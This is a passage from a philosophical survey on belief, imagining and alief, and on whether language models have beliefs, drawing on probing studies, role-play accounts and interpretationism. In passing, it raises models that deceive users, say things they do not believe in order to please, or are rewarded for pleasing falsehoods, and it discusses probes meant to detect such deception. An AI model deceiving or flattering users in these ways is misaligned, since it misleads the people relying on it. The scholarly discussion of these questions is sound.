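The two-state alternative is that Madelyn has an imagining and a separate belief. Myers considers three versions of it. In one, the belief is that her imagining is accurate. Myers thinks this requires too much, because infants and some animals appear to use imagery to solve problems without a concept of accuracy. People also often act on what they picture without assessing it.

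On another version, the separate belief is that the soup will fit. If she had this belief before imagining, she would not have needed to imagine anything. Myers argues that if she formed it afterwards, the belief cannot explain how the imagining produced or justified it.

The remaining version treats the image as filling a gap in a belief, as in "the colour of her hair is ___". Its defenders think an image alone cannot be true or false, because nothing in it determines what it is about. Myers replies that a photograph of Niagara Falls is about Niagara Falls because of what caused it, even without a caption, and that mental images could refer in a similar way.

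The idea that the belief comes afterwards seems harder to dismiss than Myers suggests. Perceptions lead to beliefs and guide movements, but most philosophers do not count them as beliefs. The functional argument may therefore show only that Madelyn's picture works like a perception. Myers can answer that people do not criticise each other for seeing badly the way they do for wishful imagining, so his case depends heavily on the epistemic argument.

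Experiments could settle part of the question. Suppose Madelyn reached her conclusion in words and then a distracting visual task disrupted her imagery. If she still poured just as skilfully, a separate belief was probably enough to guide her. If her pouring became clumsier, the image was guiding her directly, although one could still describe the image as perception-like rather than as a belief.

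### Borderline believing

*In-Between Believing* (Schwitzgebel, 2001) defines an in-between state of belief as one in which it is not quite accurate to say that a person believes a proposition, or that they fail to believe it. This definition fits Schwitzgebel's account of belief as a cluster of dispositions. Gilbert Ryle had illustrated this kind of account with an example in which believing that the ice is dangerously thin means saying so without hesitation and drawing conclusions from it, as well as skating carefully, shuddering and warning other people.

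Someone can lack one of these dispositions for an ordinary reason. A skater who doesn't see the others will not warn them, and this does not count against his belief. But some failures have no such excuse, and Schwitzgebel concludes that some people must have only part of the cluster. He compares them to a computer that crashes only after printing. Whether to call it stable depends on why someone is asking, and the most careful answer is to say when it crashes.

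Juliet is such a case. Someone predicting which side she will take in a debate can rightly say that she believes in equality, but a Black student deciding whether to take her class has good reason to say that she does not. A full description would include how she argues, how she grades and what surprises her. Schwitzgebel thinks that leading rival theories of belief also leave room for such cases, because a state can play only part of the role of a belief.

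His other examples show the same pattern. Kaipeng, a convinced Stoic, sincerely judges that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed and realises that he needs a new route, but drives towards the bridge the next morning.

Darrell Rowbottom prefers to say that Juliet alternates between a high credence in racial equality during a debate and a much lower one when she looks at her students. Schwitzgebel objects that this doesn't explain what her general attitude is while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither debates nor her students. He also thinks that both tendencies can be active at once, since Juliet could undervalue a Black student's essay on racial equality while sincerely agreeing with its conclusion.

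A defender of the alternating view could answer the lawn example by denying that Juliet has a general attitude. The essay example is stronger. If researchers measured her bias while she was arguing for equality and found it unchanged, a shift in credence between settings would not explain the bias. If the bias disappeared during the argument and returned in the classroom, the alternating view would look more plausible.

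Brie Gertler holds that such a person has two contradictory beliefs at once. Schwitzgebel replies that this invites confusion unless we specify in which respects Juliet acts on each belief, and that those details already give the in-between description. His reply is less convincing if each belief is separately stored and widely used. To support Gertler, researchers would need to show that Juliet draws new conclusions from the premise of racial inferiority across many subjects, as she does from the premise of equality. Scattered biased reactions would fit Schwitzgebel's description better.

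### Alief as a rival description

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) keeps the sharp distinction between belief and other states, and adds a new kind of state. Its opening example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors believe that it is safe, or they would not step onto it, but many tremble and hold on to the sides. Gendler says that they also have an alief, a cluster of associations that their surroundings trigger automatically. Here it links the sight of a drop with fear and an impulse to retreat.

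In another example, the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues gave people a piece of good chocolate fudge, then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc and the other like dog faeces. The participants knew that both were fudge, but were strikingly reluctant to eat the second.

Gendler argues that ordinary mental states do not explain these cases. The visitors are not uncertain, because they do not feel they have had a lucky escape when they reach the end. They have not forgotten that the glass is solid. Nor do they have what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-beliefs, which people drop when enough is at stake. Price's example is a man who avoids walking under ladders until he is about to miss a train. Gendler thinks she would cross a glass bridge to rescue her child but would still shudder on the way.

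To show that imagining is not responsible either, she cites an experiment in which Rozin's team poured sugar into two empty bottles in front of the participants. The participants then labelled one bottle as sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were still reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened with sugar from the second bottle. The label invited them to think of the bottle as free of poison, so imagining this should not have put them off. The word "cyanide" seems to have been enough to trigger the associations. Even if they briefly imagined poison before ruling it out, it is unclear why a thought they had already rejected should affect what they drank.

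Gendler also relied on priming studies, which now offer weaker support. In one, people who had rearranged sentences containing words about old age walked more slowly to the lift. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this experiment with automatic timing in 2012, they did not find the effect. Gendler's examples of the Skywalk and the fudge do not depend on this effect.

In Gendler's view, Juliet believes in equality and has a racist alief. She bases her belief on the evidence, while her automatic reactions come from habit and association. Schwitzgebel thinks this separates the two too sharply. When he starts parking in a different place, his habit of walking towards the old one may change straight away. Ashby Plant and colleagues reported that implicit bias against Black people fell during Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. But considered opinions are often slow to respond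 to evidence, especially when they are tied to a person's politics.

There may also be a simpler explanation than alief, that visitors to the Skywalk believe it is safe and have an ordinary fear of heights. Gendler considers a similar worry, that alief is only a combination of a thought, a feeling and an impulse to act, and answers that needing three terms to describe a state does not show that it consists of three separate states. Testing whether the parts change together would help to decide this. If repeated crossings removed the fear and the impulse to retreat at the same pace, this would suggest a single linked state, but separate states would be a better description if the fear faded while the impulse remained.

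Alief seems to fit the Skywalk better than Juliet. The visitors' reaction is immediate, and being certain that the glass is solid does little to stop it. Juliet's bias also affects slower judgements, such as what grade an essay deserves or which applicant to hire, and she may think carefully about these and give reasons for them. Calling all of this alief would leave little difference between an alief and a belief that she disowns.

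## Whether a language model can have beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues reject a quick argument that language models have beliefs. According to this argument, a chatbot reliably answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so it knows this, and anyone who knows something also believes it. They object that people can learn from things that know nothing. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed by, but the snow does not know about the animals. A model might likewise carry information that its users come to know, without knowing anything itself.

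A belief also has to represent the world, and philosophers disagree about whether any state inside a language model does. One of the clearer cases is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that the researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that reads a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. From these alone, the probe identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

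Even if chatbots have internal states of this kind about the Eiffel Tower, we still need to know what would make such a state a belief, because people also have representations that are not beliefs, such as imaginings.

### Truth as the standard for a model's states

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only pre-training has no beliefs, even if it represents the world:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
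2. The standard for a model's internal states is how well they help the model do what its training optimises it to do.
3. Pre-training optimises a model only to match the probabilities of tokens in its training text.
4. So the states of a pre-trained model meet their standard if they help to match the text, whether or not they are true.
5. So none of them is a belief.

The first premise is the standard of correctness that many philosophers use to distinguish belief from imagining.

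The fourth step applies even if the model forms a world model, an internal representation of what the world contains and how it works. Forming one may be the most efficient way to predict text, and much of the world model may be true. But a simpler, inaccurate world model could sometimes predict the text better. Suppose most of the training text came from novels in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. A state that represented the tower as being in Rome would then do what pre-training shaped it to do, even though it was false.

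Hofweber and colleagues think that developers can make truth a standard for a model's states. Developers can fine-tune the model with rewards for truthful answers, connect it to a camera so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera, or pre-train it on text selected for being true. The selection must be deliberate, because if the text merely happened to be true, the purpose of the model's states would still be to match the text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models "might well have beliefs".

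Fine-tuning usually rewards qualities besides truthfulness, so it may sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood more than a clumsy truth. The model's states may still be beliefs. In Hofweber and colleagues' example, a man's false belief that he is a head chef makes him more confident in the kitchen, but the belief is still defective.

### Raters who reward what they believe

Hofweber and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty themselves. Raters cannot compare an answer directly with the facts, so they reward what they believe to be true. Suppose most raters wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Training will then favour a state that represents the wall as visible. If that state is doing what training shaped it to do, its standard seems to be agreement with what raters believe instead of truth.

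The strength of this objection depends on what gives a state its function. One answer is the developers' intentions. If the developers ask raters to reward truthful answers, a rater who rewards a falsehood has made a mistake by the developers' standard. On this view, the model's states are still supposed to be true, just as a badly calibrated thermometer is still supposed to show the temperature.

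Another answer is that a state's function depends on why a process of selection kept it. Teleosemantic theories take this approach and explain what a state represents through its function. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, which have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with this state caught more flies, so evolution kept it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role of evolution for language models, because it keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors.

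The objection is stronger on this approach. Most of what raters approve is true, but when truth and approval differ, as with the Great Wall, the model is rewarded for what raters approve.

In some subjects, automatic checking avoids the difficulty. If a model's reward depends on whether its code runs correctly, a rater's mistaken opinion cannot affect the reward. But no program can check the location of the Eiffel Tower without relying on something that a person wrote down.

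The objection may also apply to children, since parents correct them according to what the parents themselves believe. Yet nobody concludes that children have no beliefs. Unlike a model that works only with text, children can also look at the world for themselves. But Hofweber and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar doubt about perception, which may connect people only to how the world appears.

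### The parallel with natural selection

Some sceptics argue that a model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences of tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that natural selection favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, yet people track the truth on many subjects as a by-product. A model might similarly track the truth because this helps it to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose next word is easier to predict with some understanding of physics.

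This does not yet answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a pre-trained model could have a largely accurate world model. They deny only that its states are *supposed* to be accurate. But human beliefs have truth as their standard, although the process that produced human brains favoured only reproduction. So a system's states can have a different standard from the process that shaped the system.

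A defender of the argument could explain the human case in two ways. The first is that evolution gave some parts of the brain the function of getting things right, because this helped people survive. Hofweber and colleagues seem to accept something similar when they suggest that perception has the function of being accurate. But then pre-training could give parts of a model the same function, because getting things right helps the model predict text.

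Alternatively, she could say that the standard for human beliefs has nothing to do with evolution. Shah and Velleman, for example, think this standard is part of the concept of belief. But then it is unclear why training should determine the standard for a model's states.

The two cases do differ, because a false belief about where a cliff ends can kill a person whatever her neighbours think, whereas pre-training penalises a model only for departing from the text. Where most of the text is wrong, pre-training therefore favours the error. But evolution may also favour some false beliefs, such as flattering ones about one's own abilities, so the difference is one of degree. It gives some reason to doubt that a pre-trained model has beliefs about subjects on which its text is unreliable, but much less reason to doubt that it has a belief about the Eiffel Tower. The argument therefore does not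 seem to establish that pre-trained models have no beliefs.

### Representation and action

According to Hofweber and colleagues, whether a system has beliefs depends partly on its history. Two networks could have identical weights, one because it was fine-tuned for truthfulness and the other because of a freak error in copying a file. They would answer every question the same way, but on this view it seems that only the fine-tuned one could have beliefs. Anyone who finds this odd may prefer an account that relies more on what a system is like now.

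Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire involves. They think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations. For example, Li and colleagues left a quarter of the possible games out of Othello-GPT's training and found that it did equally well on them. But other researchers suggest that the model chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles.

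The evidence about action is harder to interpret. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues reported in 2024 that an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after it had played the responder. More recent systems act over many steps. A coding agent, which is a language model with access to files and other software, can write a plan, change several files, run tests and try again when its plan fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the tests to pass and believes that the fault is in a particular file.

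Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about such agents. Users set the agents' goals, the agents usually start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and their behaviour results from a mixture of training and instructions that may not give them a unified set of goals. The lack of memory seems the least serious, because a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs, even if she soon loses the new ones.

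They think instability may be the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and a state that guides answers only under one wording hardly seems to be a belief. One possible response is that each conversation involves a separate agent, or instance. The believer would then be the instance, and two instances could disagree as two people can. This response does not explain an answer that changes within a single conversation.

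Another response is that a chatbot has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. This explanation could fit any pattern of answers, so to support it, researchers would need to find something inside the model that stays the same while the answers vary.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an objection based on Grace Helton's 2018 argument that people have a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so the model may seem unable to revise anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from the text of the conversation. For instance, a model often does better on a problem after a user supplies a few worked examples of similar ones.

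This reply works best for the activations that a model computes during a conversation. If Helton is right, the information in the weights may not count as belief, even though it affects what the model says. In that case, the instance running in a conversation might have beliefs while the model itself has none.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has such states explains its behaviour well. On this view, the system's internal structure matters only through its effects on behaviour.

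Lederman and Mahowald compare this kind of explanation with a rival they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are tools for passing on human writing, like libraries and printing presses. A photocopier can produce a page about Shakespeare without having any beliefs about him. The name on the copy refers to Shakespeare only because the name on the original does.

Lederman and Mahowald think the comparison is compatible with the fact that language models often write sentences nobody has written before. They imagine a simple program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name chosen at random. The new sentence might be "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. Its words and grammatical structure both come from human writing, so the program does not need beliefs to produce it.

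New names for new things are a harder case. Suppose a model writes a poem, invents a name for it and then uses that name to discuss it. The name cannot get its reference from the training text, because nobody had used it for that poem. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnists can explain such cases only by making their view much more complicated. A simpler explanation is that the model intends to refer to the poem and believes that the name will do so.

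They present this as evidence for anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true. Someone who is certain that belief requires consciousness, for example, will see talk of beliefs as only a convenient way of describing the model. Interpretationists also need more than a few successful explanations, because the attributed beliefs should make sense of the model's behaviour more generally. This will be difficult if its answers are as unstable as Goldstein and Levinstein fear. A more cautious interpretationist can attribute quasi-beliefs and leave open whether these are real beliefs.

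### Superficialism

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, also denies that belief depends on a system's deep structure. He holds that belief is a cluster of dispositions. On this view, an alien with nothing like a human brain could believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it were disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them and so on. He compares belief to personality traits. Someone is extraverted because of how she tends to act and feel, regardless of what in her brain produces those tendencies.

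He argues that this fits why people care about beliefs. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different internal structure. Even if we reserved the word "belief" for Trina's state and invented another word for Jordan's, we would still need a word for what they have in common, and that word would be more useful for choosing a birthday present.

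Unlike most interpretationists, Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions. A being that behaved like a believer but had no experiences would be an in-between case at best. Whether language models believe anything therefore depends partly on whether they are conscious, and he expects experts to disagree about that for a long time. To avoid waiting for an answer, he introduces the term "belief*", with an asterisk, for a state that requires only the right behaviour. A language model has a belief* that something is so if:

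- it consistently says so when asked directly;
- it often says so when this is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it seldom denies it or claims not to know;
- it usually draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then worked through the sequence and concluded that the answer was cobalt, without acknowledging the change. He thought it probably had no belief* on the subject. He judged that models were much more stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and probably stable enough for belief*. Later models may do better on manganese, but the same conditions for belief* would apply to them.

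Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity. The model relied on the law in some tasks and rejected it in others, so under these conditions it seems to be a borderline case of belief*.

Schwitzgebel expects people to eventually stop qualifying the word "belief" when they apply it to machines. If someone moves pills from the drawer where a hospital robot left them, and the robot looks for them there, it will be natural to say that the robot believes they are still in the drawer. He thinks this usage would change the meaning of "belief" and leave unanswered whether the robot has beliefs in today's sense.

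### Shanahan's caution and his clarification

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he does not rule out in principle that language models could have beliefs. Some readers had taken him to do so because of his earlier remark that a bare language model does not really know anything, since it only predicts sequences. Following Wittgenstein's later work, he asks how people should use the word "belief" rather than what belief really is. When he says that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word is not always appropriate for them in circumstances where it would be appropriate for a person.

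Shanahan's answer depends on the system. A bare language model takes in tokens and returns probabilities, and does nothing more until someone builds it into a larger system. He thinks it is reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in it, but misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. A chatbot at least behaves in some way, so it is natural to say that ChatGPT thinks someone wrote a paper that she didn't write, and this helps to make sense of what it says next. But Shanahan would not use the word "belief" in its full sense for a simple chatbot, because it cannot go and check whether something is true. A person who is asked whether a pot across the room is full of water can walk over, look into it and change her answer. For Shanahan, talk of belief originally belongs to situations like this.

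The need for caution decreases as developers add abilities, such as processing images, retrieving web pages, running programs or controlling a robot. Coding agents already do something similar to looking into the pot. An agent may report that a program works, run the tests, find that one fails and correct its report. It has checked a computer system rather than a room, but it has still changed what it says because of what it found. By Shanahan's own reasoning, it should be more appropriate to talk about the beliefs of these agents than about those of a simple chatbot.

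### Four conditions for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein agree that beliefs should guide behaviour, but think it would be difficult to identify a model's beliefs from behaviour alone. Economists can find out how confident a person is by offering her bets, because she wants to win. A model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change every number inside a network, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning something that marks a claim as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. They propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

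- *Accuracy*: it mostly marks true claims as true and false ones as false, on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it treats different wordings of the same claim alike, covers combinations of claims, and is roughly consistent.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way that belief requires, to produce its output.

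Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. A model can meet this requirement without being right about everything. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language would start with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than with monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that a model might have very inaccurate beliefs if its developers trained it on specially made data, as Slocum, Minder and colleagues did.

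Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a probe detects truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true from false statements with high accuracy, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that was only correlated with truth in the original statements.

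Coherence is useful because researchers can test it without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model should not mark both claims as true. Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to search for a model's beliefs. However, many other properties are equally coherent. If a novel describes a consistent world, for example, the claims that are true in the novel form a coherent set.

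Uniformity would let researchers find out what a model believes about questions they cannot answer themselves. The early evidence was somewhat unfavourable. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the activation pattern separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negated sentences. But Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity as a condition partly for practical reasons, and a person whose brain stored beliefs about cities and numbers in different ways would still have beliefs about both. Better methods might also reveal a common pattern that simple probes miss.

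None of the four conditions requires truth to be the standard of correctness for the representation. A pre-trained model could therefore meet them all, and Hofweber and colleagues would still deny that it had beliefs. The two accounts also serve different purposes. Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation that helps people predict a model's behaviour and detect deception, and for this it may not matter whether a false state is also defective.

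### Whether models use their truth signals

A probe can find information that a model never uses. For example, the activations of Othello-GPT might have recorded only the moves, and the probe might have computed the positions of the pieces from them. It was therefore important that editing the activations changed the model's predictions.

Marks and Tegmark carried out a similar test for truth. They asked a model to label statements as true or false, and altered the activations that seemed to represent truth. This could make the model label false statements as true and true ones as false, which is evidence that the model used these activations, at least for this task. But the activations could control the labels without affecting anything else the model writes. By contrast, a person's belief that it is raining affects whether she takes an umbrella as well as what she says about the weather.

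Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. A user is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then alter the model's internal state so that it represents the claim that umbrellas help keep people dry as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this suggests it was using that representation to give advice. One such result would not be enough, since the change might have disrupted the model's use of the word "umbrella" in general. Checking that the model could still describe an umbrella and spell the word would help rule this out.

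It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of truth than whether it uses a representation of grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, they know that the next verb should change from "are" to "is". But how a model should use a true belief depends on what else it is doing, because a system that tries to deceive users also needs to distinguish true statements from false ones.

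In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combined separately stored facts to answer questions that required several steps. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this as evidence that representations can interact in reasoning. The model did more than label information, because it used one piece to reach another. But this doesn't show that the model had marked the information as true, since a model might combine the premises of a story in the same way.

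Researchers have also developed tools that do not depend on lists of true and false sentences, such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features without anyone specifying those features in advance. If one of these features appeared to represent truth, researchers would still have to change it and see how the model's advice, plans and inferences were affected. Goldstein and Levinstein wrote in 2026 that they did not yet have a full answer to whether models distinguish true from false claims internally and use this distinction to decide what to write. The evidence that models use such a distinction is encouraging for particular tasks, but it does not yet establish that the distinction has the general role a belief would have.

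### The argument from rationality

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang reach a broader negative conclusion in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024). Their argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
2. Thinkers are rational by nature.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

If believing something requires the ability to think, it follows that ChatGPT has no beliefs either.

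People often fail to respond correctly to their evidence, so the second premise cannot mean that thinkers always do. A more plausible version is that every thinker has some capacity to respond correctly. The first premise must then claim that ChatGPT lacks even this capacity, not just that it makes mistakes.

Whether a language model responds to evidence depends on what counts as evidence for it. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the notion applies to current models, because these models do not perceive the world. If evidence includes the text of a conversation, models do respond to it. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-2, a much older model, improved as it received more examples, roughly as an ideal reasoner would. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that the model was responding to patterns in text and not to evidence about the world. That reply is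 more convincing for a model that only continues text than for an agent that runs a test and corrects its report.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply that the argument fails and overlooks the possibility that language models think only associatively. Someone who hears "salt" and thinks of pepper has not drawn a conclusion from evidence. Her thought is arational rather than irrational, because a mere association is not the kind of thing that evidence could support. If a mind could consist entirely of such associations, there could be thinkers that are not rational, and the second premise would be false.

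Association alone would not give language models beliefs in the usual sense. A purely associative system might produce "Paris" after "Eiffel Tower" without taking anything to be true. Its states would be more like Gendler's aliefs, except that a person with aliefs usually has beliefs too.

Association probably does not explain everything language models do, however. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised the examples. With further training, it developed a general method that represented numbers as positions on a circle, and it could then solve problems it had not seen, which memorised answers would not explain. A defender of the associative view could reply that a network trained only on arithmetic is little evidence of how a chatbot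 answers ordinary questions. That objection applies less to the several steps that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although a chain of associations can also have several steps. To distinguish inference from such a chain, researchers could change one of the intermediate facts and see whether the model's answer changes to the one that logically follows, even when the words involved rarely occur together.

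## Whether a language model imagines, plays a part or does something in between

A chatbot's user may be imagining something even if the model is not. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. On many theories of meaning, words mean something only if whoever produces them intends to communicate or follows the conventions of a language. Mallory thinks that the chatbots of 2023 did neither, so their outputs were literally meaningless. Yet people do learn facts from chatbots, such as that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso.

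Mallory explains this with Kendall Walton's account of props. A child playing with a doll imagines that the doll is a baby, and facts about the doll settle what she should imagine about the baby. Props do not need authors. Walton describes cracks in a rock that happen to spell the beginning of a story about three bears, and people could enjoy it like any other story. A chatbot's text could work the same way. The user imagines that someone is telling her something, and she learns about the real world through the game, just as people learn where the town of Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot.

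The best-known case is ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to parody a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded. Mallory suggests the secretary imagined she was talking to an intelligent being without believing it. Her request for privacy fits both explanations. To decide between them, we would need to know what she did outside the conversation, such as whether she worried about the program when someone switched it off.

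This account describes the user's attitude and leaves the model's attitude open. A doll and an actor can both be part of a game of make-believe, but the doll imagines nothing, while the actor may imagine a great deal. Someone who asks a chatbot where the Eiffel Tower is might imagine that a speaker is answering her, and come to believe that the tower is in Paris. We can't infer from either attitude what state, if any, the model is in.

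### Playing a character

In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed that chatbots play roles. Berger and Dung, in *Mask or Mind?*, illustrate the idea with a GPT model that, when asked what made it anxious, described its heart racing and its palms sweating before a speech. The model has no heart or palms, but the character it was presenting would have both. On this view, beliefs belong to the character, just as Hamlet, not the actor, believes he is stabbing Claudius when he kills Polonius.

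A human actor playing a character still has his own beliefs about the theatre and the audience. Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as "role play all the way down", which suggests that nothing behind the character has beliefs of its own. In later work, Shanahan is more open to the possibility that some systems built on language models have beliefs.

In another version of the idea, from Marks and colleagues (2026), pre-training teaches a model to represent many characters. To continue an award speech by Taylor Swift, for example, the model needs some representation of what she believes and wants. Fine-tuning then favours one character, the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has any mental states of its own. According to Berger and Dung, research on deception implicitly takes a third view, that models play a part in some situations and act on their own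 beliefs and desires in others.

None of these views implies that a model imagines anything. Berger and Dung use "role play" to mean behaving to some degree like an agent with mental states without having those states. They note that this has little in common with what psychologists call pretend play. A child who pretends to be a cat imagines that she is one, but a model could role-play in Berger and Dung's sense without imagining or believing anything.

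Berger and Dung are mainly interested in deception, but their argument about how to test for role play also applies to belief:

1. A model role-plays a character if it behaves like the character without having the character's mental states. It *realises* the character if it has those states.
2. A good role-player behaves much like the character, so most behaviour is compatible with both.
3. There are many theories of role play, and between them they can explain almost any result. A testable theory must therefore say in advance which characters a model plays, when it plays them and how.
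4. A model that is only playing a role should sometimes drop it. If it never does, this is evidence that it realises the character.
5. If every internal state that might be a belief changes its content with the character, this supports the view that the model only simulates believers. If some such state stays the same, this counts against the view that everything a model does is role play.

The fourth step, which draws on work by David Chalmers, is most persuasive to interpretationists, who identify beliefs by how well they explain behaviour. Someone who thinks belief depends on internal mechanisms could accept that a model plays the same role permanently. Berger and Dung allow for this, but say defenders of role play would then have to explain how a permanent role differs from real belief.

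The fifth step needs a control, because beliefs can also change during a conversation. Suppose a user gives a model forged documents placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model starts to talk like someone who accepts them. The internal state and the character have both changed, but the model may have just responded to bad evidence. A better test would change the character without providing evidence, for instance by asking the model to play someone bad at geography.

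### Frankish's chat game

In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), Frankish argues that language models have many beliefs but only one basic desire. He adopts Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism, which emphasises prediction.

Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It added that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to visit the town of the wedding should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. In another trial it answered Paris, so the belief may not have been very stable.

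People want to inform or warn each other because they have needs that they cannot meet alone, and Frankish sees no such needs in a language model. He compares the model to a chess computer, whose moves we can explain by attributing to it only a desire to play chess. A language model's game is the "chat game", in which the player has to reply to text as a cooperative person would, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules for one session. Asking for a story changes the rule about truthfulness, and asking for verse changes the rule about style. On this view, the model is making moves in a game, so it never really asserts anything, even in reply to a plain question.

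This account can explain the Eiffel Tower example without any imagining. The model believes throughout that the tower is in Paris. When a user asks for a story set in an altered Europe, it also believes that a sentence placing the tower in Rome is a good move. This resembles Langland-Hassan's view that a reader who imagines something in a novel is judging that it is true in the novel. Chasid's main objections to that view concern spontaneous daydreams and the dismay people feel at a film they already know. A chatbot writing a story on request shows little sign of either, so the claim that imagining reduces to belief may be easier to defend for models than for people.

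Frankish allows that the model's beliefs might instead be about sentences. For example, it might believe that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" satisfies the rule of truthfulness. He compares such beliefs to what Dennett calls opinions. A quiz contestant who hardly knows who Balzac was might bet that this sentence is true. She is not imagining, because she takes the sentence to be true, but her opinion affects little besides what she says. If all of a model's states were like this, they would be cases of in-between believing.

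The comparison to a game fits a chatbot that only produces text. An agent that looks up trains to Paris and buys a ticket also acts on what it says. Frankish attributes many desires to people because their words are connected to so much other behaviour, and similar reasoning might justify attributing more desires to such an agent. He could still reply that the agent has no needs of its own and that buying the ticket is another move in the game.

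### Whether imagining requires belief

Even if language models have no beliefs, and so never take what they say to be true, it does not follow that they are imagining all the time. Desires are neither beliefs nor imaginings, and a thermostat neither believes nor imagines anything. Similarly, even if Hofweber and colleagues are right that truth is not the standard for a pre-trained model's states, this would not show that those states are imaginings.

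A model without beliefs may also be unable to imagine, because entertaining something as fictional or possible seems to require some view of what is actual. Several of the usual marks of imagining also depend on belief, since what a person imagines draws on their beliefs but mostly stays separate from them. And if Langland-Hassan is right that imagining reduces to other attitudes, such as belief and desire, a system with none of these attitudes cannot imagine.

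One could reply that we need the concept of belief to explain what imagining is, but that an imaginer need not have any beliefs. We explain what an orphan is by mentioning living parents, yet everyone in a village could be an orphan. A creature that only ever dreamed might likewise imagine without believing. A purely imagining system is therefore conceivable, but we would need a positive reason to think that a language model is one. The contrast between a model's stories and its plain answers could not be that reason, because a purely imagining system would be imagining in both cases. Someone who denies that models have beliefs can therefore more simply say that models play roles in the technical sense and neither believe nor imagine.

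### The Eiffel Tower in four settings

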